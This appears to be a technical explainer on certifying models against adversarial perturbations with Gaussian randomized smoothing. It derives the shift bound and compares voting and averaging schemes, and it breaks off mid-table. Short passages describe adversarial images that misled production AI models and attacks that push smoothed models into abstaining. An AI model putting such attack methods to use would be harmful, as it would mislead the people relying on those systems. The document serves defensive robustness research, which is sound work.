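# Majority voting, expected-value, median and center smoothing: four ways to certify a model under Gaussian noise

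## How Gaussian noise yields a guarantee

Randomized smoothing makes a machine-learning model provably stable against small changes to its input. It runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and combines the outputs into one answer. Two nearby inputs then produce similar distributions of outputs, and an inequality for the normal (Gaussian) distribution limits how much they can differ. Four widely used rules for combining the outputs all rely on this inequality: taking the most common label (majority voting), the average (expected-value smoothing), the median (median smoothing), or the center of the smallest ball that holds half the outputs (center smoothing).

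### Adversarial perturbations and the threat model

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make a model get the input wrong. Current systems remain vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used an attack technique from 2016 to make slightly altered images that misled production models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

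Researchers have proposed many defences, but others have broken most of them. Zhang and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods, Athalye and colleagues got past seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference, and Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they examined from 2018 to 2020. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a test against known attacks can show only that those attacks failed. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the answer.

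The size of a perturbation, written ε, is its Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input coordinate. Cohen and colleagues give the example of images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, where a perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps.

This threat model assumes a strong attacker. In the version described in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), the attacker knows the model's weights and the clean input, and may submit any input within distance ε of the clean one. Only the noise is unknown to the attacker, because the defender draws it fresh for every query, after the attacker has committed to an input.

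### From base model to smoothed model

Smoothing turns any model f, the base model, into a smoothed model g, which is the one people deploy. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, to every coordinate of the input x. It then runs f on the noisy inputs and collects the outputs, which form a probability distribution. Finally, it summarises that distribution as a single answer, which is the output of g.

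The rule in the third step is the smoothing scheme. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, define it as a map from probability distributions over the base model's outputs to final answers:

g(x) = scheme(distribution of f(x + noise)).

(Usage varies. *EvA (2025)*, for example, uses "smoothing scheme" for the noise rather than the summary.) The definition is useful because it separates the choice of noise from the choice of scheme. The noise determines which input changes the guarantee covers, and with Gaussian noise those changes are measured by Euclidean length. The scheme determines the kind of answer and how to measure a change in it.

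The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 97, while the perturbations have a length of about 1. Ordinary image models do badly on such noisy inputs because they weren't trained on them. The theorem holds for any f, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness (2026)* notes that useful certificates in practice need a base model that handles noise well, typically one trained on noisy data. Alternatively, a denoiser can clean the input before it reaches the model.

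### The shift bound

Any event concerning the output, such as "the label is cat", has some probability p at x. The event happens when the noisy input lands in some region S of input space, so p is the fraction of the Gaussian around x that lies inside S. If an attacker moves x by a vector δ of length ε, the Gaussian moves with it, but S stays fixed. The guarantee requires finding the smallest fraction of the moved Gaussian that could still lie inside S, given p and ε.

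For a large neural network nobody knows the shape of S. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the worst shape among all those with the same p, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, finds it. Give every point z a price, namely its density under the moved Gaussian divided by its density under the original one. For two Gaussians with the same σ the price works out as

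exp( (2 δ·(z − x) − ε²) / 2σ² ).

The ratio of the moved Gaussian's density to the original's at z depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The worst region has probability p under the original Gaussian and as little as possible under the moved one, so it consists of the points with the lowest ratio, which are the ones furthest back against the direction of the attack. Adding points in this order until their probability reaches p produces a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other region with the same p must replace part of the half-space with points beyond the boundary, where the ratio is higher, so it has more probability under the moved Gaussian.

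The rest is one-dimensional. Measured along δ, the noisy inputs around x follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. The wall then stands at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the attack the Gaussian has moved ε towards the wall, the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − ε, and the half-space holds probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). Taking the most expensive points first gives the opposite extreme. Together these are the shift bound:

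Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) ≤ probability after the change ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

For p = 0.9 and ε/σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The wall starts 1.28σ away and ends up 0.78σ away, and Φ(0.78) is about 0.783. On the other side, Φ(1.78) is about 0.963. So an event with probability 90% keeps a probability between 78.3% and 96.3%, whichever direction the attacker chose. Larger perturbations widen the range quickly:

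| ε/σ | Least possible probability | Greatest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.25 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.963 |
| 1 | 0.611 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.236 | above 0.999 |

The formula does not depend on the architecture of f or the number of input coordinates. Noise in directions other than δ does not affect the result.

The bound is also tight. No better one can be derived from p, σ and ε alone, because a base model whose decision boundary is the flat wall attains it exactly. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences (2026)* traces the bound's history. Lecuyer and colleagues first derived a valid but loose guarantee from differential privacy, Li and colleagues tightened it using Rényi divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), and Cohen and colleagues derived the tight bound. Salman and colleagues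 then reached the same result by another route, showing in effect that Φ⁻¹ of the probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of input change.

### Why one bound serves four schemes

The derivation requires only a yes/no event about the output, which need not involve labels. Zargarbashi and colleagues state the result more generally, for the average under noise of any function with values between 0 and 1. Schuchardt and colleagues show that yes/no events are enough for all four schemes. Majority voting uses "the output is label k". Expected-value and median smoothing both use "the output is at most t", for one or more thresholds t. Center smoothing uses "the output lies within distance r of the smoothed answer". In every case the defender estimates the probabilities of such events at x, applies the shift bound to them, and works out what the scheme could return in the worst case. The schemes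 differ in how much of the output distribution they use and in how robust their summaries are to a shift in the probabilities.

### Certified radius and output bound

Schuchardt and colleagues describe a model as robust if changing the input by at most ε changes the answer by at most some allowed amount. Fixing either bound and solving for the other gives a certificate.

When the allowed output change is fixed, the certificate is a certified radius, the largest perturbation size for which the property holds. Labels are certified this way because the only interesting allowance is no change. Suppose the top label has probability 0.9. The smoothed label stays the same as long as that probability stays above one half, so setting its lower bound, Φ(1.28 − ε/σ), equal to 0.5 gives a radius of 1.28σ.

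A certificate can instead fix the perturbation size and bound how much the smoothed answer can change. This suits numbers, boxes, images and other outputs that can be slightly wrong. Schuchardt and colleagues use both forms. For a model that labels three-dimensional point clouds, they report the share of predictions that are correct and provably constant at each perturbation size. For a model that predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms, where a tiny change does no harm, they report an upper bound on the change at each perturbation size.

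Where outputs have a distance, both forms come from the same curve of output bound against ε, and the value of ε at which the bound reaches the allowance is a certified radius. Both guarantees are conservative. A certificate rules out harmful perturbations inside the radius but gives little information about whether one exists just outside it. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found a label-changing perturbation within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images and within twice the radius for 53%. The true figures may be higher, because an attack can miss a perturbation that exists, but real networks need not match the half-space worst case.

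### Why certificates hold only with high probability

The shift bound requires p, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. The defender estimates p by running f on a finite number of noisy copies and counting the results. Using this estimate directly would sometimes overstate the radius, so the defender replaces it with a confidence limit, usually from the Clopper–Pearson interval for binomial counts. The probability that the limit falls on the wrong side of the true p is at most a chosen value, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001.

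The correction can shrink the radius considerably when there are few samples. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies give the top label, the lower limit at that failure probability is about 0.867, and the radius falls from 1.28σ to 1.11σ. With 90,000 of 100,000, the radius is about 1.26σ. If the samples are inconclusive, the procedure abstains, meaning it returns no answer.

An attacker can also exploit abstention. The certificate describes the ideal smoothed model, which uses exact probabilities, while the deployed version relies on a sample. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can stay just inside the certified radius and push the top label's probability down to barely over one half. The ideal model still returns the same label, but the deployed version will often abstain.

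*LipNeXt (2026)*, which develops a rival method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate requires far more samples. The claim about samples looks overstated. In the example with 100,000 samples, cutting the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion shrinks the radius only from about 1.26σ to about 1.25σ. Whether a small failure probability is acceptable depends on the user's requirements, but sampling cannot reduce it to zero.

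### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people take certificates to guarantee far more than they do. A certificate for a label bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but it does not show that the label is correct. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 whatever the input. Every input gets a certificate, even though the classifier is useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and have a certified radius of at least a given size. Computing it requires the true labels, which a deployed system does not have.

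A certificate also doesn't show whether someone has already tampered with the input, since a successfully attacked input can have a certified radius of its own. But Euclidean distance is symmetric, so if the attacker moved the input by less than the radius certified at the received input, the smoothed model would have given the same answer for the clean original. Cullen and colleagues accept this argument, but it depends on knowing a limit on how far the attacker can move the input, and real attackers need not stay within one. They add that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search.

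They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and respond that a word like "guarantee" may lead users to drop other safeguards. They offer no measurements of whether users do this, but the mathematical limits hold either way.

The choice of distance matters in practice because a slight rotation of an image can be a large Euclidean change, which a small radius does not cover. Many attackers limit the change to each value rather than the total Euclidean length. By the conversion that Cullen and colleagues give, a Euclidean radius r in d dimensions covers every perturbation that changes each coordinate by less than r/√d. For a 224-by-224 colour image, a radius of 1.0 therefore covers changes of up to about two thirds of one brightness step per value. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 steps per value, which on an image of that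 size can add up to a Euclidean length of about 12. The headline ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues stop at a radius of 3.

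## Majority voting for class labels

Majority voting is the standard scheme for classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list. It returns the most common label among the noisy copies. pA is the share of noisy copies that get the top label, and pB is the share that get the runner-up. If the classifier labels 90% of a photograph's noisy copies "cat", 5% "fox" and the rest various other animals, the smoothed label is "cat", with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.05.

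### The case for voting

Cohen and colleagues argue for majority voting because its guarantee is strong. The label stays the same within the certified radius, so the user doesn't have to allow for any output error. The shift bound also holds for any base model, so the defender can use one as large as the budget allows.

They also show that the bound remains tight for votes, so nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. For any perturbation longer than the certified radius, some base model with the same pA and pB has a smoothed label that changes. This model gives the top label a half-space on the side the attack moves away from and the runner-up a half-space on the side it moves toward, so the attack lowers the top label's vote share and raises the runner-up's as fast as the bound permits.

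For a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. For other base models, it can be much smaller than the true distance. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a one-dimensional input and σ = 1. Suppose the base model returns label B between −0.61 and 0.61 and label A everywhere else. At an input of 0, A gets about 54% of the votes, which certifies a radius of only 0.1. But B's share of the votes is about 46% at 0 and falls as the input moves away in either direction, so the smoothed model returns A for every input and the true radius is infinite.

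So a better radius needs more information than the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives a larger one for base models whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate (a Lipschitz constant). That rate is hard to bound. For a 110-layer network trained with noise at σ = 0.5, a search near the test inputs found a rate of about 19, but a search can miss steeper places, so 19 is not a proven upper bound. The bound the paper could prove, by multiplying the layers' rates, was about 10 billion, so for ordinary networks the vote shares remain the only practical basis for a certificate.

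### How the smoothed model predicts and certifies

Cohen and colleagues use separate procedures for prediction and certification, because naming the top label takes far fewer samples than bounding its share.

To predict, the smoothed model runs the base model on n noisy copies of the input and takes the two most common labels. It then tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have split their votes so unevenly. If the test's p-value is at most the chosen failure probability, the model returns the leading label, and otherwise it abstains. At a failure probability of 0.001, if the two labels share 100 votes, the leading label needs at least 67 of them. The chance of returning a label other than the true majority label is at most the failure probability.

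On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image. The model abstained on 12% of images and labelled 65% correctly. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1% and labelled 69% correctly. The smoothed model would have mislabelled most of the additional images it abstained on with 100 copies.

Certification has to produce a radius as well as a label:

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess at the top one.
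2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the label's share, at a failure probability of 0.001.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The fresh copies matter because a label that comes first in a small sample has often had some luck, so its share in that sample tends to overstate its true share. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm, because a label that is not the true winner has a true share of at most one half, and the procedure will almost always abstain. With 100,000 copies, the label needs about 50.5% of the votes to get any certificate, and with 10,000 copies it needs about 51.5%.

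This procedure is slow, taking 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on 2019 hardware. *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second model to estimate the radius without sampling, gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying all 50,000 validation images. *LipNeXt* lists this slowness as one of its main objections to smoothing.

Some of this sampling is avoidable. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that users often want to know only whether an input is robust at one particular radius. Ten samples may be enough to show that the input has no chance of being certified at that radius, making the other 99,990 unnecessary. His procedure updates its confidence limits as samples arrive and stops once they are tight enough to decide. The limits stay valid whenever it stops, unlike those of an ordinary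 confidence interval recomputed after each sample.

Voráček also shortens the confidence interval. Clopper–Pearson is the shortest interval that uses no extra randomness, but it is wider than necessary because vote counts are whole numbers. Adding a random draw between neighbouring counts makes the error rate exactly equal to the stated one. The gain is largest when nearly all the votes agree, which is also when small changes in the vote share change the radius most.

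### The one-class and two-class radii

The certification procedure above uses only the top label's share. A formula that also uses the runner-up's share can certify more. The smoothed label survives a perturbation of size ε as long as the least possible share of the top label exceeds the greatest possible share of the runner-up. By the shift bound, that means

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ε/σ) > Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ε/σ).

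Since Φ is increasing, the comparison can be made inside the brackets, and solving for ε gives the two-class radius:

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

If pB is unknown, it is still at most 1 − pA. Substituting that worst case gives the one-class radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA). The one-class radius treats every vote against the top label as a vote for a single rival. For σ = 0.5 the two compare as follows:

| pA | pB | One-class radius | Two-class radius |
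|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | none | 0.18 |

In the last row, the top label is well ahead but has less than half the votes. The two-class formula can certify this case, but the one-class formula cannot with any number of samples, because it treats the other 55% as if a single rival held it all. Such cases become more common as the noise level rises, because heavy noise spreads the votes over many labels.

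The two-class radius needs more confidence limits, though, because the defender must bound the share of every other label. The runner-up in a sample may not be the true runner-up. Delattre and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the failure probability by the number of intervals. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and an overall failure probability of 0.001, each interval may fail with a probability of at most one in a million. They use a counterexample to show that dividing by two, as if only the top two labels mattered, does not guarantee the stated confidence level, and they attribute this mistake to earlier work, including Voráček's.

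Even after the correction, the two-class radius can be larger than the one-class radius, depending on how the remaining votes are split. Suppose 10,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5 give 9,000 votes to the top label and 500 to the runner-up. The one-class radius is about 0.61, and the two-class radius with 1,000 corrected intervals is about 0.69. If all 1,000 remaining votes go to one rival instead, the two-class radius drops to about 0.60, slightly below the one-class radius.

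Delattre and colleagues reduce the number of intervals by grouping classes. The method uses a first sample of 100 copies to pick the top label and the runner-up, and puts all other classes into one bucket. If the bucket has more votes than the runner-up, the method separates out the bucket's largest class, and repeats this until the bucket is no longer ahead. It then computes the limits from a fresh sample. No class can have a larger share than its bucket, so the bucket's upper limit holds for every class in it. The method typically needs 3 to 5 intervals instead of 1,000. With three, the radius in the 9,000-to-500 example rises to about 0.70.

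The tests used 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The one-class radius did better at low noise, and the two-class radius with the full correction did better at high noise. The grouped version stayed close to the better of the two and sometimes beat both, with slightly larger gains on ImageNet. It needs no extra runs of the base model, so there seems to be little reason not to use it.

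Most work still uses the one-class radius. Cohen and colleagues chose it because they found that votes against the top label usually went to one rival, in which case the two formulas give nearly the same radius. Voráček calls it the common convention, and *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) found it in the released code of a recent certification project whose theory would have allowed the two-class version. However, Cullen and colleagues state the two-class form, with limits that hold for all classes at once, and *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) also bounds both shares. Different papers therefore do not always compute their published radii the same way.

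### Certified accuracy from 2019 to the present

In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet images. Cohen and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on noisy images and tried to certify 500 test images. They certified the correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of them with σ = 0.25, and within a radius of 3.0 for 12% with σ = 1.0.

Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects such figures for the small chance that a certificate is wrong. At 99.9% confidence, the correction lowers the 49% only to about 48%.

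Most of the progress since then has come from better base models. One successful method, from Carlini and colleagues, uses a diffusion model to denoise the input before an ordinary classifier labels it. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for this method and for two systems that choose a noise level for each input. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images with a correct certified label at each radius. The 2019 results used 100,000 noisy copies per image and the others 10,000, all at a failure probability of 0.001.

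| Base model or system | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained network (2019) | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise-trained network (2019) | 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 |
| Noise-trained network (2019) | 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 |
| Denoiser and classifier | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Denoiser and classifier | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
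| Multiscale | 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

At σ = 0.5, the newer base model raises certified accuracy by about 15 points at a radius of 1.0 but only about 6 at 1.5. The zeros appear because a finite sample limits the radius that can be certified at each noise level. More noise raises this limit but lowers accuracy at small radii, so any single noise level favours either small or large radii.

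Dual smoothing is meant to avoid that choice. One smoothed model votes on which noise level suits the input, and a second uses that level to vote on the label. Each vote has its own certified radius, and the smaller one applies because neither the noise level nor the label can change within it. The system splits the failure probability between the two votes. On CIFAR-10, certifying an input took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

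The paper reports that dual smoothing improves on Multiscale, an earlier system that also varies the noise, by a relative 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Multiscale is well ahead at a radius of 2.0, and the plain denoiser and classifier at σ = 0.5 beats dual smoothing at the three smaller radii. On ImageNet, dual smoothing therefore offers a single system that is a few points worse than the fixed σ = 0.5 model at those radii but certifies 17% at a radius of 2.0, where the fixed model certifies nothing.

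Using a denoiser improves on the 2019 results in some settings but not others. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy rose from 22% in 2019 to 28.6% with an off-the-shelf denoiser and classifier. At σ = 1.0 and a radius of 1.5, it fell from 14% to 10.3%. Most of this drop is probably due to training, since the 2019 network was trained on noise at σ = 1.0 and the off-the-shelf classifier was not.

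Denoising also increases running time because the diffusion model must process every noisy copy. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, report that one method with repeated denoising took 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet image using 10,000 copies. Their alternative trains one network to represent a clean image and its noisy versions in the same way, so that a single pass replaces separate denoising and classification. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than the recipe of Carlini and colleagues, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

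Many papers summarise such results in one number, the average certified radius over the test set. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this number can be badly misleading. The radius grows without limit as pA approaches 1, so a few very easy inputs can dominate the average, and even a trivial classifier can score arbitrarily high. They reached the best average then reported on CIFAR-10 with a training method that discarded hard images. They also found that existing training methods had raised the average while making models less robust on hard inputs. Certified accuracy at several stated radii is harder to inflate this way.

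### Lost confidence and discrete labels

Majority voting uses only the base model's top label for each noisy copy, and Delattre and colleagues note that a label carries no information about confidence. If the base model scores every noisy copy 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "fox", the vote is unanimous, and the certificate is the same as if every copy had scored 0.99 for "cat". Averaging the scores would preserve the difference between these two cases.

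Defenders of voting can answer that the certificate concerns the label, and the label in this example is stable. The noise is much larger than the attack, yet it did not change the label of any copy. When a narrow margin is fragile, the noise will change the labels of some copies and pA will fall, so the vote share already measures the kind of confidence that matters for robustness.

Votes also have a statistical advantage because they are yes/no outcomes, for which Clopper–Pearson gives exact confidence limits. Averages of continuous scores need general inequalities such as Hoeffding's or Bernstein's. If 99% of 10,000 noisy copies vote for the same class at σ = 0.5, Clopper–Pearson gives a radius of about 1.11, while Hoeffding's inequality, applied to scores with the same average, gives about 0.95. This advantage does not always hold. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in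 Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that Bernstein-type limits become tighter when the scores vary little from copy to copy.

The defenders of majority voting seem to have the stronger argument when a user needs only a stable label. But a doctor deciding whether to order another test may care a great deal whether the model's confidence is 0.51 or 0.99, and a vote certificate does not limit how much that confidence can change.

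Voting also requires outputs that can match exactly. If a model estimates a car's speed, hardly any two noisy copies of the input will produce exactly the same value, so there is no majority. One solution is to limit the outputs to a short list. Dual smoothing does this for the noise level, choosing among 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 by majority vote. This works when a few coarse options are enough, but rounding speeds to the nearest 10 km/h would create artificial boundaries. The votes for a car travelling at about 55 km/h would be split between 50 and 60, and the smoothed model might abstain even though all the noisy estimates were within 1 km/h of each other.

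## Expected-value smoothing for scores and numbers

Expected-value smoothing returns g(x) = E[f(x + noise)], where E is the average of the base model f's outputs over the noise added to the input x. This works for numeric outputs, such as an estimate that a car is moving at 55 km/h, because noisy estimates have an average even if no two match exactly. For a classifier, the smoothed model averages each class's score over the noisy copies of the input and returns the class with the highest average.

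### The case for averaging

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, certified average scores before Cohen and colleagues certified votes. Small input changes can cause large changes in a network's scores, and Lecuyer and colleagues wanted to limit how far the scores could move. They took the limit from differential privacy, a theory of randomised database computations whose distribution of results barely changes when one record is changed. Treating the input's features as the records gives an interval that contains each class's average score under attack. The label is safe if the top class's interval lies entirely above every other class's.

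*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the base model's output lies between 0 and 1, the average changes by at most √(2/π)/σ, about 0.80/σ, per unit of input change. The paper's result about Φ⁻¹, which is another form of the shift bound, is sharper. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) restates it as a limit on the slope of the average, φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. This limit shrinks as the average approaches either end of its range. It is 0.40/σ when the average is 0.5, 0.18/σ at 0.9 and 0.03/σ at 0.99.

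An average changes gradually as the input changes, unlike a majority label, which stays constant and then jumps. It therefore has an output bound at every perturbation size and never has to abstain because of a tie. It also has a gradient, which Salman and colleagues used to search for attacks on the smoothed model during training.

The other argument is that voting discards the classifier's confidence. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) compared certified radius with the softmax score, a positive number the classifier gives each class, with the scores for all classes adding up to one. They used the networks Cohen and colleagues had trained, with σ = 0.25, and found very little correlation. Some CIFAR-10 images had high scores and small radii, and many ImageNet images had low scores and large radii. ImageNet scores may be lower because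 1,000 classes share the total, but the radius still can't be used in place of the score.

Averaging lets the user certify the score itself. For the doctor in the previous section, if ε/σ = 0.5, an average score of 0.99 cannot fall below 0.966, while an average of 0.51 could fall to 0.317. The scores of an overconfident base model can be certified too. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate doesn't show that the score is well calibrated, meaning that predictions with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time.

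### The bounded-mean certificate

The figures for the doctor come from a certificate that uses only the average and the limits of the output. Suppose the output always lies between l and u. Define p as the position of the average between those limits:

p = (g(x) − l) / (u − l).

After an input change of size ε, the average is at least

l + (u − l) Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

and at most the same expression with a plus sign before ε/σ. Kumar and colleagues prove this by extending the Neyman–Pearson argument from yes/no events to functions with values in a range. The worst base model returns u on one side of a flat wall and l on the other, so that p is simply the probability of landing on the u side. The shift bound then applies to p as it would to a vote share.

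Apart from ε/σ, only p matters, and the limits then set the scale. Two models with the same limits and the same average get the same certificate, even if one returns nearly the same number for every noisy copy and the other swings between the extremes. The choice of limits therefore has a large effect. For an average of 55 km/h and ε/σ = 0.5, the bounds are:

| Output limits (km/h) | p | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
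|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 70 | 0.50 | 49.3 | 60.7 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.55 | 35.4 | 73.4 |
| 0 to 200 | 0.275 | 27.2 | 92.2 |

The noisy estimates could be identical in all three rows, but the defender knows less about what the model might return elsewhere, so the certificate must cover more possible outputs.

For class scores, l = 0 and u = 1, so p is the average score. The scores add up to one, so a class whose average stays above one half must be the top class. This gives a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the one-class radius with the average score in place of the vote share.

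### Tightening the bound with the whole distribution

Kumar and colleagues argue that the bounded-mean certificate discards most of the information the defender has measured. Suppose a base model scores the top class 0.55 on every noisy copy of the input. Given only that average, the worst case is a model that scores 1 on 55% of the noise and 0 on the rest, so the certified radius is just 0.126σ. But the sampled scores are all 0.55, which rules that model out. A score that equals 0.55 with probability one stays at 0.55 after any shift of the Gaussian, so the true radius is infinite.

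Their certificate uses the distribution of scores, in these steps:

1. Run the base model on many noisy copies and record the score of the predicted class.
2. Choose thresholds s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ. Kumar and colleagues sort the scores and space the thresholds so that equal numbers of scores fall between them.
3. For each threshold, find the share of copies scoring at least that much, and subtract a margin for sampling error.
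4. Apply the shift bound to each share, to get the smallest share that could still clear the threshold after the attack.
5. Add up the result: l, plus (s₁ − l) times the first reduced share, plus (s₂ − s₁) times the second, and so on.
6. Search for the largest ε at which this total stays above the required confidence.

Step 5 works because a score can be split into the increments between thresholds. Every copy scores at least l, copies that clear s₁ add at least s₁ − l, and those that also clear s₂ add at least another s₂ − s₁. The fraction of copies that clear each threshold has its own lower bound.

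Suppose 60% of noisy copies score 0.9, 30% score 0.7, 8% score 0.5 and 2% score 0. The average is 0.79. With exact probabilities and ε/σ = 0.5, the calculation is:

| Threshold | Share before | Least share after | Height of step | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.940 | 0.5 | 0.470 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.783 | 0.2 | 0.157 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.403 | 0.2 | 0.081 |

The average score stays above 0.70. The bounded-mean certificate, which knows only the 0.79, allows a drop to 0.62.

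With exact probabilities and enough thresholds, the bound from the distribution is never worse than the bound from the mean. The function Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), which turns a share p into its reduced share, is convex, so reducing each threshold's share and then averaging gives at least as much as averaging first and reducing once. The two bounds are equal only when every threshold has the same share, which happens when all outputs are at l or u. This is true of votes, whose only values are 0 and 1, so their average determines the whole distribution.

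The margin in step 3 comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers all thresholds at once. It is about 0.006 with the 100,000 copies and failure probability of 0.001 that Kumar and colleagues used. A margin of that size matters little in the middle of the range but much more near the ends. In the constant 0.55 example, the defender must allow for 0.6% of the noise giving a score of 0, and an attack could make that part much more likely. This reduces the radius from infinity to about 1.17σ, which is still nine times the radius from the mean alone.

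In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, the certificate based on the distribution gave clearly higher certified accuracy than the one based on the mean at several required confidence levels. On CIFAR-10, the bounded-mean certificate still mostly did worse when Kumar and colleagues gave it an unfair advantage by using the sample average with no correction for sampling error.

They also tried a second measure of confidence, the margin by which a class's score exceeds the highest other score. If the average margin is above zero, the class has the highest average score, even when that score is below one half. For plain label certification, using the margin did slightly better than requiring an average score above one half. The margin serves the same purpose for average scores as the two-class radius does for votes.

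Later work found the same benefit in conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. An attacker can try to push the true label out of the set. A defence by Gendler and colleagues used only the average of the smoothed scores. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, instead used the distribution bound of Kumar and colleagues and got smaller sets with the same guarantee on every dataset they tried.

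### Soft votes against hard votes

Averaging scores is often called soft voting, and ordinary majority voting is called hard voting. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) covers both with one formula, which applies a map to each noisy copy's scores and then averages the results. Majority voting is the average obtained when the map sends the top score to 1 and all others to 0.

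That loss can help or hurt, depending on the scores. If class A in a two-class problem scores 0.6 on every noisy copy, it wins the vote unanimously, but its average score is only 0.6. If A instead scores 1.0 on 45% of the copies and 0.4 on the other 55%, it loses the vote by 45 to 55, but its average score is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.67. The table gives the radius within which A provably remains the answer, first with exact probabilities and then with 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001.

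| Scores of class A | Probabilities | Votes | Average, mean only | Average, whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | exact | unlimited | 0.25σ | unlimited |
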